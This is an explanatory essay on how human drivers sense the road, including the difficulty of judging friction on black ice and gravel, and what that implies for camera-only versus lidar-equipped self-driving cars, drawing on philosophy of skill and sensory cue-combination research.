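# Human Perception as a Model for Self-Driving: Sight, Hearing, Road Feel and the Anticipation of Hazards

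## What drivers sense, and why ice and gravel are hard

A driver watches the road, hears the tyres and the traffic, and feels the car's motion through the steering wheel, the seat and the balance organs of the inner ear. An experienced driver also expects certain dangers in certain places before sensing them. Engineers who build self-driving cars often take the human driver as the standard to reach, and sometimes as evidence of which sensors a car needs. Human drivers and self-driving cars are hardest to compare on slippery roads, because nobody can see friction directly.

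A driver is on a country road early on a winter morning. It rained the evening before, the sky has since cleared, and the dashboard thermometer shows −1 °C. Trees shade a bridge ahead, and its surface looks a little darker than the road before it, perhaps wet. The driver lifts off the accelerator well before the bridge, crosses it slowly with the wheels straight, and speeds up again on the far side, without the tyres slipping at any point.

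The driver based that decision less on the road surface than on the temperature, the rain, the early hour, the shade and the bridge itself, which all suggested ice. The dark patch was consistent with that. The Weather Guys' *Why do bridges ice before the road?* (2017) explains that a bridge loses heat through its sides and underside as well as its top, while the ground keeps warming an ordinary road from below. Handwerk warns in *What is black ice?* (2026) that the pavement can be colder than the air, so ice may remain when the thermometer reads above freezing. If the bridge was merely wet, the driver will probably never find out, so expectations of this kind are seldom corrected.

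### The senses of a driver

Vision is the only sense that lets the driver perceive the road ahead, including the course of the lane, the other vehicles, and the colour and shine of the surface. The driver can also judge the car's speed and direction from optic flow, the way the scene streams past the eyes as the car moves. The eyes probably do not register acceleration directly.

The vestibular system, a set of organs in the inner ear, senses the head's movement. Its fluid-filled canals respond when the head rotates, as it does when a car turns or begins to spin. Beside them are the otoliths, small grains in a jelly that lag behind when the head speeds up or slows down, bending the hairs beneath them. Tilting the head back bends these hairs in the same way as accelerating forwards, so the signal from the otoliths is ambiguous.

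Receptors in the skin, muscles and joints make up the somatosensory system, which senses touch, force and the position of the limbs. In the arms, some receptors measure muscle length and others measure muscle force. Together they let a driver judge how far the steering wheel has turned and how hard it pushes back. Engineers use the term "road feel" for what a driver learns about the tyres and the road surface through the wheel, pedals and seat, and much of it comes through the somatosensory system.

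Researchers have paid less attention to hearing. Drivers hear sirens and horns from vehicles out of sight, the speed of the engine, and tyre noise, which changes with the surface. *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, a section of Britain's official Highway Code, lists near-silent tyres and steering that feels unresponsive as signs of ice. Wallman and Åström (2001), in the Swedish review *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, also list tyre sound among the things drivers adjust to, along with the look of the road, the weather and the sliding movements of the car. The brain combines these cues into one estimate, giving more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time.

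### Preview and feedback

In 1978 the engineer Edmund Donges divided steering into two tasks that drivers perform at the same time. The first is preview, in which the driver sees a bend coming, knows roughly how the car responds to the wheel, and begins to turn before the car has strayed from its line. The second is feedback, in which the driver senses that a gust of wind or a rut has pushed the car off its line and corrects the error. Mole, Kountouriotis and Billington (2016), in *Optic Flow Speed Modulates Guidance Level Control*, call much the same tasks guidance control and compensatory control.

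Drivers use vision for both feedback and anticipation. The inner ear, muscles and skin provide feedback, because they respond to motion and force that the car has already produced. Hearing also mostly provides feedback, although a siren or traffic bulletin can warn of something further on.

Ordinary steering needs little preview. In a 1995 experiment, Land and Horwood found that drivers who could see only two parts of the road, 0.53 and 0.93 seconds ahead of the car, steered as well as they did with a full view. On straight roads, drivers tend to look one to two seconds ahead, which is 22 to 44 metres at 80 km/h. Feedback is also delayed, by roughly 0.05 to 0.23 seconds for the vestibular sense and 0.18 to 0.32 seconds for vision in studies of pilots doing control tasks. During the visual delay, a car at 80 km/h travels four to seven metres.

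Donges was writing about steering, but his division also works for speed. A driver who slows before the bridge is using preview, while one who eases off because the rear of the car has started to slide is using feedback and is already on the ice. A careful driver can also use feedback to improve preview. The Highway Code recommends braking gently in a safe place to check the grip, which helps the driver choose a speed for the next stretch of road.

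The driver's knowledge of bridges and cold mornings is also part of preview, though the senses didn't supply it at the time. Statisticians use the term "prior" for a belief held before the current evidence comes in. When there are few visual clues about the surface ahead, the driver has to rely mostly on the prior.

### Friction, grip and slip

The coefficient of friction, written μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on the road divided by the load on that tyre. Grip is the horizontal force a tyre can still supply for braking, accelerating or turning. All three share one limit, so a driver who brakes hard in a bend has little grip left for turning, even on dry asphalt, where μ is high.

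Slip is the difference between how a tyre rolls or points and how it moves over the road. A braking tyre turns a little more slowly than a freely rolling one would at the same car speed, and the force it produces depends on that difference. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola (2022), in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, place maximum friction near 20 per cent slip. A locked wheel, at 100 per cent slip, usually has somewhat less friction.

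The stopping distance follows in a few steps. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². On a level road, full braking produces a friction force of μmg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². That force has to remove all the energy over the stopping distance d, so ½mv² = μmgd. The mass cancels, which leaves:

d = v² / (2μg)

From 80 km/h (v = 22.2 metres per second), the car stops in about 31 metres and just under three seconds when μ is 0.8, but needs about 250 metres and almost 23 seconds when μ is 0.1. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola give a milder example, a 14-second stop from 100 km/h on hard ice, and remark that so long a time is "not easy to believe without an experience".

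The distances below come from putting typical values of μ from three publications into the formula. *A statistical forecast model for road surface friction* (Hippi, Juga and Nurmi, 2010) describes the range that the Finnish Meteorological Institute works with. *Frictional Characteristics of Roadside Grass Types* (Cenek, Jamieson and McLarin, 2016) reprints a table that crash investigators use. *Vehicle Traction Experiments on Snow and Ice* (1996) reports braking tests with an ordinary mid-size car.

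| Surface | μ | Stopping distance from 80 km/h | Source of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.80 | 31 m | Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola |
| Wet asphalt | 0.50 | 50 m | Cenek and colleagues |
| Gravel and dirt road | 0.35 | 72 m | Cenek and colleagues |
| Hard ice | 0.20 | 126 m | Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola |
| Ice under a thin film of water | 0.10 | 252 m | Hippi and colleagues |
| Bare ice at −6 °C | 0.09 | 280 m | *Vehicle Traction Experiments on Snow and Ice* |

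These figures are approximate and leave out the driver's reaction time, which adds about 22 metres for every second. The crash investigators' table has dry asphalt at 0.65, well below the Finnish value. Zein's Canadian review, *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (2009), notes that friction readings change with the tyre's tread and rubber, the speed and the texture of the road, and that one device can differ by about 5 per cent between two consecutive runs over the same surface. The difference between dry road and ice is much larger than these variations. The Highway Code's advice to allow for stopping distances up to ten times longer on ice and snow is close to the eightfold difference between 0.8 and 0.1.

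Quick reactions cannot close such a gap, because reacting a whole second sooner saves only 22 metres, while the ice adds 220. The driver can change the speed, though, and because the distance grows with the square of the speed, a car travelling at 28 km/h can still stop within 31 metres on ice with μ at 0.1. The driver has to choose that speed early, since at 80 km/h the stopping distance on such ice equals more than eleven seconds of travel, far beyond the second or two of preview that steering requires.

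A car that slows gently, at half a metre per second squared, needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.05, which even bare ice can provide. A driver can therefore move onto ice and feel hardly anything wrong through the seat or steering until they brake, turn or accelerate harder.

### Black ice and loose gravel

Black ice is a thin, transparent layer of ice that looks black, like bare or wet asphalt, because the road shows through. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Black ice* defines the term as a popular name for glaze, which may form when light rain or drizzle falls on a road that is below 0 °C. More often, according to Handwerk, rain or melted snow already on the road freezes after dark. In the slides to their paper, Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola say that a layer of 30 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs, can reduce friction dramatically.

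A driver who does notice such a patch will most likely mistake it for water, though ice can be far more slippery. At a road weather station in south-eastern Finland, Hippi and colleagues found that friction on a wet surface fell no lower than about 0.5, even with a lot of water. Ice can lower it to 0.1. The same dark shine could therefore mean a stopping distance of 50 metres or 250. Handwerk suggests looking for areas that are shinier than the surrounding pavement or reflect headlights differently, but cautions drivers not to count on spotting every patch. The patches are also often small, so the dry road just behind the car is poor evidence about the next few metres.

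A driver can recognise ice without knowing how slippery it is. Salty water freezes into softer ice that tyres can break up. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola write that the friction coefficient is probably above 0.40 on a millimetre of this soft ice and possibly below 0.20 on a millimetre of hard ice. They photographed two nearby roads at the same time, in light snow at about −6 °C. One had a coefficient below 0.40 in its wheel tracks and the other had more than 0.60, a difference due to some extra salt. Drivers can rarely know when a road was last salted. Weather forecasters also lack this information, and the model that Hippi and colleagues built often predicted too little friction because it had no data on salting and ploughing.

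Loose gravel is a layer of stones not bound to the surface beneath. Drivers can usually see it and hear it under the car, but its grip is harder to judge. *Updating Side Friction Factors for Design of Unpaved Roads* compared the values in a US Forest Service handbook with newer measurements, and found friction on gravel up to 100 per cent higher than the handbook's figures for braking and traction. Sideways friction, which holds a car in a bend, was 2 to 2.5 times the handbook's median values for gravel and snow. Underestimating friction is a safe error for a road designer, but the size of these differences shows that knowing a surface is gravel is a poor guide to its grip.

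Braking habits that work on other surfaces can also fail on gravel. Antilock brakes (ABS) release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking, which on most surfaces shortens the stop and keeps the car steerable. Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, tested nine vehicles with ABS on and off. On five centimetres of loose crushed limestone, all nine stopped in a shorter distance with ABS off, and ABS lengthened the stops by 27.2 per cent on average. A locked tyre ploughs into the stones, which slows the car more than rolling over them does, but the driver loses steering because locked front wheels cannot turn the car.

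The first difficulty with black ice is noticing that the surface has changed. On gravel, the driver knows what lies ahead but still has to guess what speed is safe.

### What a self-driving car senses

A learned driving system is software whose driving behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The car can have cameras, which serve the same purpose as eyes, and may also have radar, lidar or both, which have no human counterpart. Radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects by sending out radio waves and detecting their reflections, while lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Some cars also have microphones, mainly to detect sirens.

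A car also measures its own wheel speeds, acceleration, rate of rotation and steering torque. These vehicle-motion signals correspond loosely to what a driver senses through the inner ear and the hands, and they are not new. Seven of the nine vehicles that Forkenbrock and colleagues tested, all from model years 1993 to 1997, had a speed sensor on every wheel. A car may record these signals without the learned part of its software using them.

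Such signals carry information about friction. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) presents FrictionMap, a method that estimates the friction coefficient along a car's path from commonly available on-board sensor data. The simulated test drive was deliberately aggressive because all the methods compared need considerable slip to identify the coefficient, and how well FrictionMap would work in natural driving remains uncertain. A driver's hands and inner ear have much the same limitation. To anticipate the grip on the bridge ahead, a machine also needs either something it can detect from a distance or a well-founded expectation.

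People may be worse at judging friction than the driver at the bridge suggests. Zein mentions a Swedish experiment which concluded that drivers are very poor at judging different friction conditions. If that holds generally, a machine might match the average driver on ice without being very good at judging friction. Whether learned driving systems can equal or surpass people, and whether they need anything like road feel to do so, depends partly on how well people do it.

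## What human driving is said to prove about machines

People can drive, so human senses and a human brain must be enough for driving. People have drawn different conclusions from this about self-driving cars. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also uses lidar and radar. Some engineers want to give cars a sense of touch for the road, and some philosophers describe skilled driving as dependent on having a body.

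### Eyes and a brain

The best-known argument comes from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that humans drive with two eyes and a "biological neural net", so a silicon one with eight cameras should do "dramatically better". A silicon neural net is software that learns from examples and is loosely modelled on brain cells. In a post reported by Gizmodo, Musk wrote that "the entire road system is designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers".

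Tesla's engineers have taken the comparison quite literally. According to the notes in *post Tesla AI day 2021*, the company likened the car to an animal in a presentation. In a transcript published by CEO Interviews, the speaker calls the cameras an "artificial retina" and the network the car's visual cortex, after the part of the brain that processes sight. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* dates Tesla's break with the rest of the industry to 2016. For nearly two decades before that, most engineers had agreed that an automated car needed cameras, lidar and radar to make up for one another's weaknesses.

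The argument has three premises:

1. People drive using only their eyes and their brain.
2. Cameras can supply everything that a driver's eyes supply.
3. A neural network can do with those images what a driver's brain does.

If all three claims are true, a car with cameras and a good enough network can drive as well as a person. But the claims are separate, and different observations would count against each one.

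The claim that people drive using only sight would be weakened if drivers with good eyesight drove worse after losing their hearing, their balance or the feeling in their limbs. Musk's remark about the road system only partly supports the claim. Signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed to be seen, but the system also uses sirens, and rumble strips that warn drifting drivers through sound and vibration. Drivers must also handle ice, which isn't part of the system's design.

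Cameras would fall short of eyes if drivers could see hazards that were missing from the cameras' images. Pets on dark streets may be one such hazard. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin had just extended its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert, a persistent critic of Tesla's approach, takes this as an admission that cameras are weak in the dark. But people also struggle to see grey kittens at night, and they are allowed to drive at any hour. Tesla's cameras may be worse than eyes in low light, or Tesla may be holding its cars to a higher standard than human drivers. Finding out would require comparing drivers and cameras on the same dark street.

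The claim about the network would fail if the images showed a hazard and the software kept missing it, however much training it received. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on camera-based self-driving, points to the "long tail" of rare situations. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, he notes that an automatic brake that assists a driver can miss the occasional pedestrian and still be acceptable, while a car in full control has a margin of error of fractions of a per cent. A human brain handles many rare situations by drawing on knowledge gained outside the car, such as what a child learns about ice by slipping on a frozen puddle.

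Even if every premise is true, the argument is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible because it already exists. Since the existing example is human driving, the argument proves only that human-level safety is possible. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, makes this point in a talk described in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He accepts people as a "proof of existence" for driving with eyes alone, and considers cameras a reasonable choice for roughly matching human performance or for assisting a driver. He objects to using cameras alone when the aim is to be much safer than people.

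Musk's supporters answer, with good reason, that human drivers vary. Many crashes happen because the driver was drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car that always drove like a sober, attentive person would be much safer than the average driver without sensing anything more, and eight cameras can watch every direction at once. This argument is weaker for black ice, because an attentive driver may still mistake it for water, and a machine that copied the driver's eyes and attention would make the same mistake.

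### Is driving 90 per cent visual?

Musk and Dolgov disagree about cameras, but both say that people drive with their eyes, and much of the scientific literature has said nearly the same. Higgins and Wood (1996) write that it is virtually impossible to read about driving without finding the statement that 90 per cent of the information required is visual. They say this makes it easy to see why licensing authorities give so much weight to a test of visual acuity, and they ask whether evidence supports such standards.

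Sivak (1996), writing in the same year as Higgins and Wood, examined the figure itself in *The information that drivers use* through a theoretical discussion, a citation search and a review of the evidence. He found no data that could yield an accurate number and no system of measurement that would make such a number meaningful.

The visual share of the information used in driving is hard to calculate because it depends on what is counted. Driving would be well over 99 per cent visual if one counted data, since a camera delivers millions of values in every image and a wheel-speed sensor might deliver a hundred a second. But most of the image is sky, verge and buildings, and a sudden change in one wheel's speed may be the only sign that the car is on ice. Counting decisions gives no clear answer either, because a driver who slows before a bridge in frost may combine the sight of the bridge,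 the thermometer reading and a memory of the evening's rain in a single decision. One could also remove each sense and measure how much worse people drive. They could not drive at all without sight, so this test would make driving 100 per cent visual and leave nothing for the other senses, even if losing them also caused crashes.

Sivak did not show that the true figure is below 90 per cent, and sight is clearly indispensable to driving. But Musk's argument holds only if sight is also sufficient, which does not follow from its being indispensable.

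Tesla's cars don't cleanly test the claim that sight alone is enough for driving. According to CEO Interviews, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has described the company's Full Self-Driving software as a neural network that uses only cameras, without radar, lidar or high-definition maps. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a summary of one of his talks, lists the network's inputs as video from several cameras, maps and kinematic data (measurements of the car's motion). The two descriptions are compatible if "only cameras" refers to outward-looking sensors and the maps are ordinary ones. But then the kinematic data gives the car a rough counterpart to the inner ear. If Teslas came to drive better than people, that would show that a car can do without lidar, but not that sight alone is enough.

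### Sensing more than people do

Waymo's argument begins with the limits of human driving. Dolgov says that anyone aiming for full autonomy and strongly superhuman performance finds that weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Others in the industry have said similar things. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, that lidar and radar are important to safety "under all conditions". Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that lidar can still detect what is in front of a car when the camera is completely blinded. The reasoning runs as follows:

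1. A car with nobody at the wheel should be much safer than a human driver.
2. Cameras share some weaknesses with eyes, such as darkness, glare and dust, and dirt can cover their lenses.
3. Lidar and radar keep working in many of the conditions that defeat cameras.
4. Software can merge the signals into a better picture than any one sensor provides.

Dolgov illustrated the argument with examples from Waymo's cars. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another, children chased dogs across an unlit street. In a third, a tree branch got stuck on a car and its wipers could not remove it, so the car used its remaining sensors to drive back to the depot.

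He also explained why early progress can mislead. Engineers count reliability in nines: 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Dolgov says each further nine takes roughly ten times as much effort as the one before. A company that chooses its sensors for quick early gains may therefore discover only years later that it has reached a plateau. He has far more experience of this than most people, but Waymo has also committed itself to lidar. His examples show that cameras sometimes fail where lidar does not, but they don't establish how reliable a camera-only system could become before it stops improving.

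The gain from combining sensors depends on whether they fail together. If a camera missed one pedestrian in a thousand and a lidar independently missed one in a thousand, both would miss a pedestrian only once in a million. Real failures are less independent, since heavy snow can hide a pedestrian from both at once. Radar works better in snow and fog, which is one reason for using all three sensors.

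Musk has rejected lidar for years. At an investor event described in *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019), he called it "lame" and "a fool's errand". He made a more substantial objection in August 2025, writing that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025). "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked. He added that this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

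Contention between sensors is a real engineering problem. If radar registers a metal sign as an obstacle, the car can brake unnecessarily, and the software has to resolve the conflict between readings. People face the same problem whenever signals from their eyes and inner ear conflict, and they manage without giving up either sense. Removing a sensor eliminates its conflicts with the others, including those that might have revealed an error.

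Musk's highway example turned out to be a poor one. Futurism noted at the time that Waymo had been testing on highways around Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. In November 2025, according to *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025), the company began carrying selected customers on freeways with no driver, in cars with five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras. Disagreement between sensors evidently did not prevent highway driving, though it may still have drawbacks.

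Another reply is that lidar is only a shortcut. *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* describes Tesla's view that self-driving needs superb computer vision anyway, and that lidar adds nothing once a company has it. Most of Tesla's rivals thought they could achieve self-driving sooner by pairing less perfect vision with lidar's reliable measurements. In remarks reported by Webull, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, calls the combination of lidar and cameras the "right solution", but allows that cameras alone might reach superhuman safety at some point. Uber's partners all use the combination, so he too has an interest.

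The case for extra sensors would weaken if a camera-only fleet drove without supervision in the same places, at the same hours and in the same weather as Waymo's, and had as few serious crashes. The mileage is still far from comparable. Tesla's camera-only fleet had 380,000 unsupervised miles in August 2026, compared with Waymo's 220 million.

On slippery roads, the extra sensors help less directly, because a thin film of ice doesn't change the distances, shapes and speeds they measure. The strength of the reflected light may hint at the state of the surface, but even an exact measurement of the distance to the next vehicle isn't enough to determine whether the car can stop in time.

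### A sense of touch for the road

Specialists in vehicle dynamics, the study of how cars respond to the forces on their tyres, have long tried to estimate friction from a car's own movements. FrictionMap is a recent example. Some companies now sell software for the purpose. One of them, Tactile Mobility of Israel, advertises its product as a way for cars to feel the road. Such companies profit if carmakers believe that something is missing, but that doesn't make their argument wrong:

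1. Grip depends on the contact between tyre and road, and the look of the surface is a poor guide to it.
2. The forces on the tyres leave traces in signals that the car already records, such as wheel speeds and steering torque.
3. Human drivers feel the same forces through the steering wheel and seat, and use them to choose a safe speed.
4. The software that chooses a self-driving car's speed makes too little use of these signals.

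The Finnish measurements on wet and icy roads support the first premise. The second is ordinary physics, although a gently driven car leaves only faint traces.

The fourth premise is harder to judge. Antilock brakes already give most cars a limited sense of touch, but they do not set the car's speed as it approaches a bend. Tesla's network apparently receives motion data, but that doesn't mean it has learned to slow down in response. An experimenter could train the same network twice, once with the motion signals and once without, and compare the two on ice. If they drove equally well, the argument would be much weaker.

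It would also be weaker if people made little use of road feel. The Swedish experiment mentioned by Zein raises that possibility, because it found drivers very poor at judging friction. Road feel also comes late, because drivers can't feel ice until the tyres are on it.

Defenders of touch can answer that what one car feels can warn another. If the first car to cross a frozen bridge measures its grip and passes the result on, the next car can slow down before it gets there. A driver who once skidded on that bridge can also slow down early, from memory, but cannot share the experience with every other driver on the road.

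### Skill in the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* that as learners improve, they depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) uses driving as one of its main examples.

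In Dreyfus's account, a novice driver follows rules based on things anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine and changes up when it sounds as if it is racing. A competent driver leaving a freeway considers the speed, the road surface and the time available, decides that the car is going too fast, and then has to work out what to do. A proficient driver approaching a curve on a rainy day feels "in the seat of one's pants" that the speed is dangerous, but must still choose between braking and easing off the accelerator. An expert lifts off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without deliberating.

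He believes that emotion is necessary for reaching the later stages. Learners have to care about their choices, enjoy the successes and brood over the mistakes, and he cites Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, who stopped improving if they stayed detached. He compares the novice to a computer following a program. One can build an argument against self-driving cars from this:

1. Expert drivers respond to whole situations without applying rules.
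2. They acquire that ability only through a body, by way of experiences that matter to them.
3. A computer applies rules, has no such body, and has nothing at stake.

This would mean that a computer can drive like a beginner but never like an expert. Software that took wet curves as well as an expert, across many curves and kinds of rain, would be evidence against that claim.

The claim that computers apply rules has held up least well. It described the programs of the 1980s accurately, but a learned driving system has no written rule for each situation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla replaced its older code with a single network trained from end to end. Elluswamy said the company had found it "really difficult" to put human values into code. A network that was trained on millions of examples and cannot produce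 a reason for slowing down resembles Dreyfus's expert more than his novice.

As for having something at stake, Dreyfus repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess programs are good at attaining their goal but do not give a damn about winning. Haugeland thus concedes that a program can attain its goal without caring about it, and a passenger mainly wants the car to stay on the road.

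The feeling that Dreyfus places in the seat of the driver's pants on a wet curve may be largely a visual judgement of speed combined with a prior expectation about wet roads. A car at speed v on a curve of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 60 km/h on a flat curve with a radius of 100 metres, this is 2.8 metres per second squared, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.28. The driver feels that acceleration, but it is the same on a wet road as on a dry one. The driver can therefore feel how much grip the car is using, but has to judge how much is left from something else, such as the steering, the look of the road or past experience of rain. A driver who is still approaching the curve has no sideways acceleration to feel.

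His account rests more on description than measurement. The closest it comes to a test is an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that an expert can choose well without deliberate analysis, at least in chess. The result may not extend to expert drivers judging an icy road, because they see their mistakes far less often than chess players do.

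O’Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, explain the body's contribution differently. They argue that the experience of driving a Porsche consists of how the car accelerates when the driver presses the pedal, how it handles turns and how smoothly it changes gear, together with the driver's confident knowledge of all this. No special sensation makes up the experience. They call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which a person's actions change what the senses receive.

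This fits slippery roads well. On ice, the car no longer responds to the pedals and the wheel as the driver has learned to expect. The driver can discover this only by using them, so the Highway Code's advice to test the brakes gently makes sense.

But the account gives little support to the idea that machines cannot acquire the skill. O'Regan and Noë themselves say that a missile guidance system has "mastery" of how the image of its target shifts when the missile turns or slows. Software that had learned how a car responds to steering and braking on many surfaces would have mastery in the same sense. The only body it would need is the car, with its wheels, brakes and sensors that register the results of its actions.

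Another question is whether conscious feeling contributes anything to driving. The philosopher David Armstrong described a driver who "comes to" after a long, unbroken journey and realises that he has driven for miles without being aware of what he was doing. He kept the car on the road and perhaps used the brake and clutch. In the passage quoted by Futility Closet (2019), Armstrong concludes that the driver must have perceived the road: "If he did not, the car would be in a ditch." But the driver was not aware of perceiving it. O'Regan and Noë give the more everyday example of someone who talks to a friend while driving and adjusts the steering and speed without noticing the colour of the car ahead. They write that such a driver is no different from an automatic pilot with respect to what goes unnoticed.

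If people can steer without being aware of the road, then driving may require signals from the eyes, hands and inner ear but not the conscious feeling of them. A machine would then need a substitute only for the signals. A driver's inability to remember the road is not conclusive evidence of this, because the driver may have been aware of it at every moment and then forgotten it.

Armstrong's example also comes from an unusually easy kind of driving. *Wertheim's hypothesis on 'highway hypnosis'* describes "driving without attention" as a state of sleepiness and lapses that follows long periods on very predictable, uneventful roads. A driver in that state can follow the lane, but the example gives no reason to think he would connect a clear sky, a wet evening and a shaded bridge, and slow down in time.

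## How the brain combines the senses

The driver at the shaded bridge merged several clues into one judgement. Psychologists call the merging of sensory estimates cue combination, and they have a mathematical theory of how a brain should do it. They have tested the theory mostly on tasks much simpler than driving, such as judging the height of a bar or the direction a seat is moving. People often, but not always, come close to its predictions.

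### Weighting by reliability

Every sense is subject to error. If someone judged the same direction of travel a hundred times by sight alone, the answers would scatter around an average. The standard deviation, σ, is the usual measure of that scatter and is called the spread here. Its square, σ², is the variance. A reliable sense has a small variance.

Suppose sight gives the estimate S₁ with variance σ₁², and the inner ear gives S₂ with variance σ₂². The combined estimate is a weighted average:

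S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

If the two senses err independently, the variance of this average is w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂². The weights that make it as small as possible are proportional to the inverse of each variance:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = (1/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With these weights, the variance of the combined estimate is

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The variance of the combined estimate is always smaller than that of either sense alone. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) sets out the weighting rule for any number of senses: each sense's weight is its inverse variance divided by the sum of all the inverse variances.

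Suppose a driver judges the car's heading, its direction of travel, with a spread of 2° by sight and 3° by the inner ear. The variances are 4 and 9, so sight gets a weight of 9/13 and the inner ear 4/13. If sight indicates straight ahead and the inner ear indicates 2.6° to the right, the combined estimate is 0.8° to the right. Its variance is 36/13, which gives a spread of about 1.7°, roughly a sixth smaller than with sight alone.

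Real figures are less balanced. *Systematic Biases in Human Heading Estimation* reports that people can detect heading differences as small as about 1° by sight and 4° without it. If those were the spreads, sight would get a weight of 16/17, and adding the inner ear would reduce the spread by only 3 per cent. The inner ear should help more when the driver sees poorly. In fog, for example, the spread for sight might also grow to 4°. The two senses would then get equal weight, and combining them would reduce the spread to 2.8°.

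The inner ear and vision also have different weaknesses. *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity*, a 2026 review, describes how the inner ear responds mainly to changes in motion and gives little information at a constant speed. Vision registers steady motion well, but it can leave unclear whether the viewer or the surroundings are moving. To a driver waiting at a light, a lorry rolling forward in the next lane can look much like their own car rolling back.

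### Testing the rule on people

Ernst and Banks (2002) carried out the best-known test, using sight and touch. Four people judged the height of a virtual bar, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or both. A screen reflected in a mirror showed the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and two motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb as a solid object would. The experimenters could make sight less reliable without affecting touch by shifting the dots at random.

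They first measured each sense separately. By touch, people could detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent. By sight, people could detect a difference of 4 per cent when the dots were undisturbed, but the difference had to reach 20 per cent when the disturbance was greatest. Putting these thresholds into the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.8 in the clearest condition and 0.15 in the noisiest.

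Next, the experimenters made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and asked the four participants to compare the bar with another. As the noise increased, their judgements shifted from the seen height towards the felt height by about as much as the formula predicted. They were more precise with both senses than with either one. The noise level changed unpredictably from one trial to the next, and participants saw and felt each bar for only one second, so their brains must have adjusted the weights within that second. None of them noticed that sight and touch disagreed.

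Earlier researchers saw vision override touch so often that they called the effect "visual capture". If the brain weights each sense by its precision, vision usually dominates because it is usually more precise, not because the brain always favours it. This is another reason to doubt that driving is 90 per cent visual, since vision's share would change with visibility, for example in fog.

The brain could follow the rule without calculating any variances. Ernst and Banks suggest that different neurons respond most to different heights. The peak of activity across these neurons is sharp when the view is clear and broad when it is blurred. Multiplying the pattern from sight by the pattern from touch gives a peak that lies closer to the sharper of the two, as the rule requires.

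Judging one's heading is closer to what a driver does. *Visual–Vestibular Integration for Self-Motion Perception* (2012) describes experiments in which monkeys on a moving platform reported whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. One monkey's threshold was 3.6° by sight, 3.5° by the inner ear and 2.3° with both, slightly better than the 2.5° that the formula gives. In 2009, Fetsch and colleagues varied the quality of the visual motion for monkeys and people. Both changed how much weight they gave each sense from one trial to the next, though they relied on the inner ear a little more than they should have. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* extends the finding to judging how far one has moved sideways.

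Other results fit the theory less well. De Winkel, Soyka and colleagues (2013), in *Integration of visual and inertial cues in the perception of angular self-motion*, studied rotation about a vertical axis, the axis about which a car turns or spins. Eight people felt pairs of two-second rotations while watching a moving pattern of stripes, and judged which rotation was faster. Only three became more precise with both senses in the way the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that the others may not have perceived the stripes and the rotation as belonging together, or may have used fixed weights. They also question their method, because they measured the precision of sight in people who were sitting still, and it may differ when people are moving.

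The display also affects how well people combine sight with bodily motion. In a 2011 experiment by Butler and colleagues, people combined the two optimally 90 per cent of the time when each eye received its own image, giving a sense of depth, but 60 per cent of the time otherwise. Some apparent failures may therefore come from unconvincing scenery, which isn't a problem on a real road.

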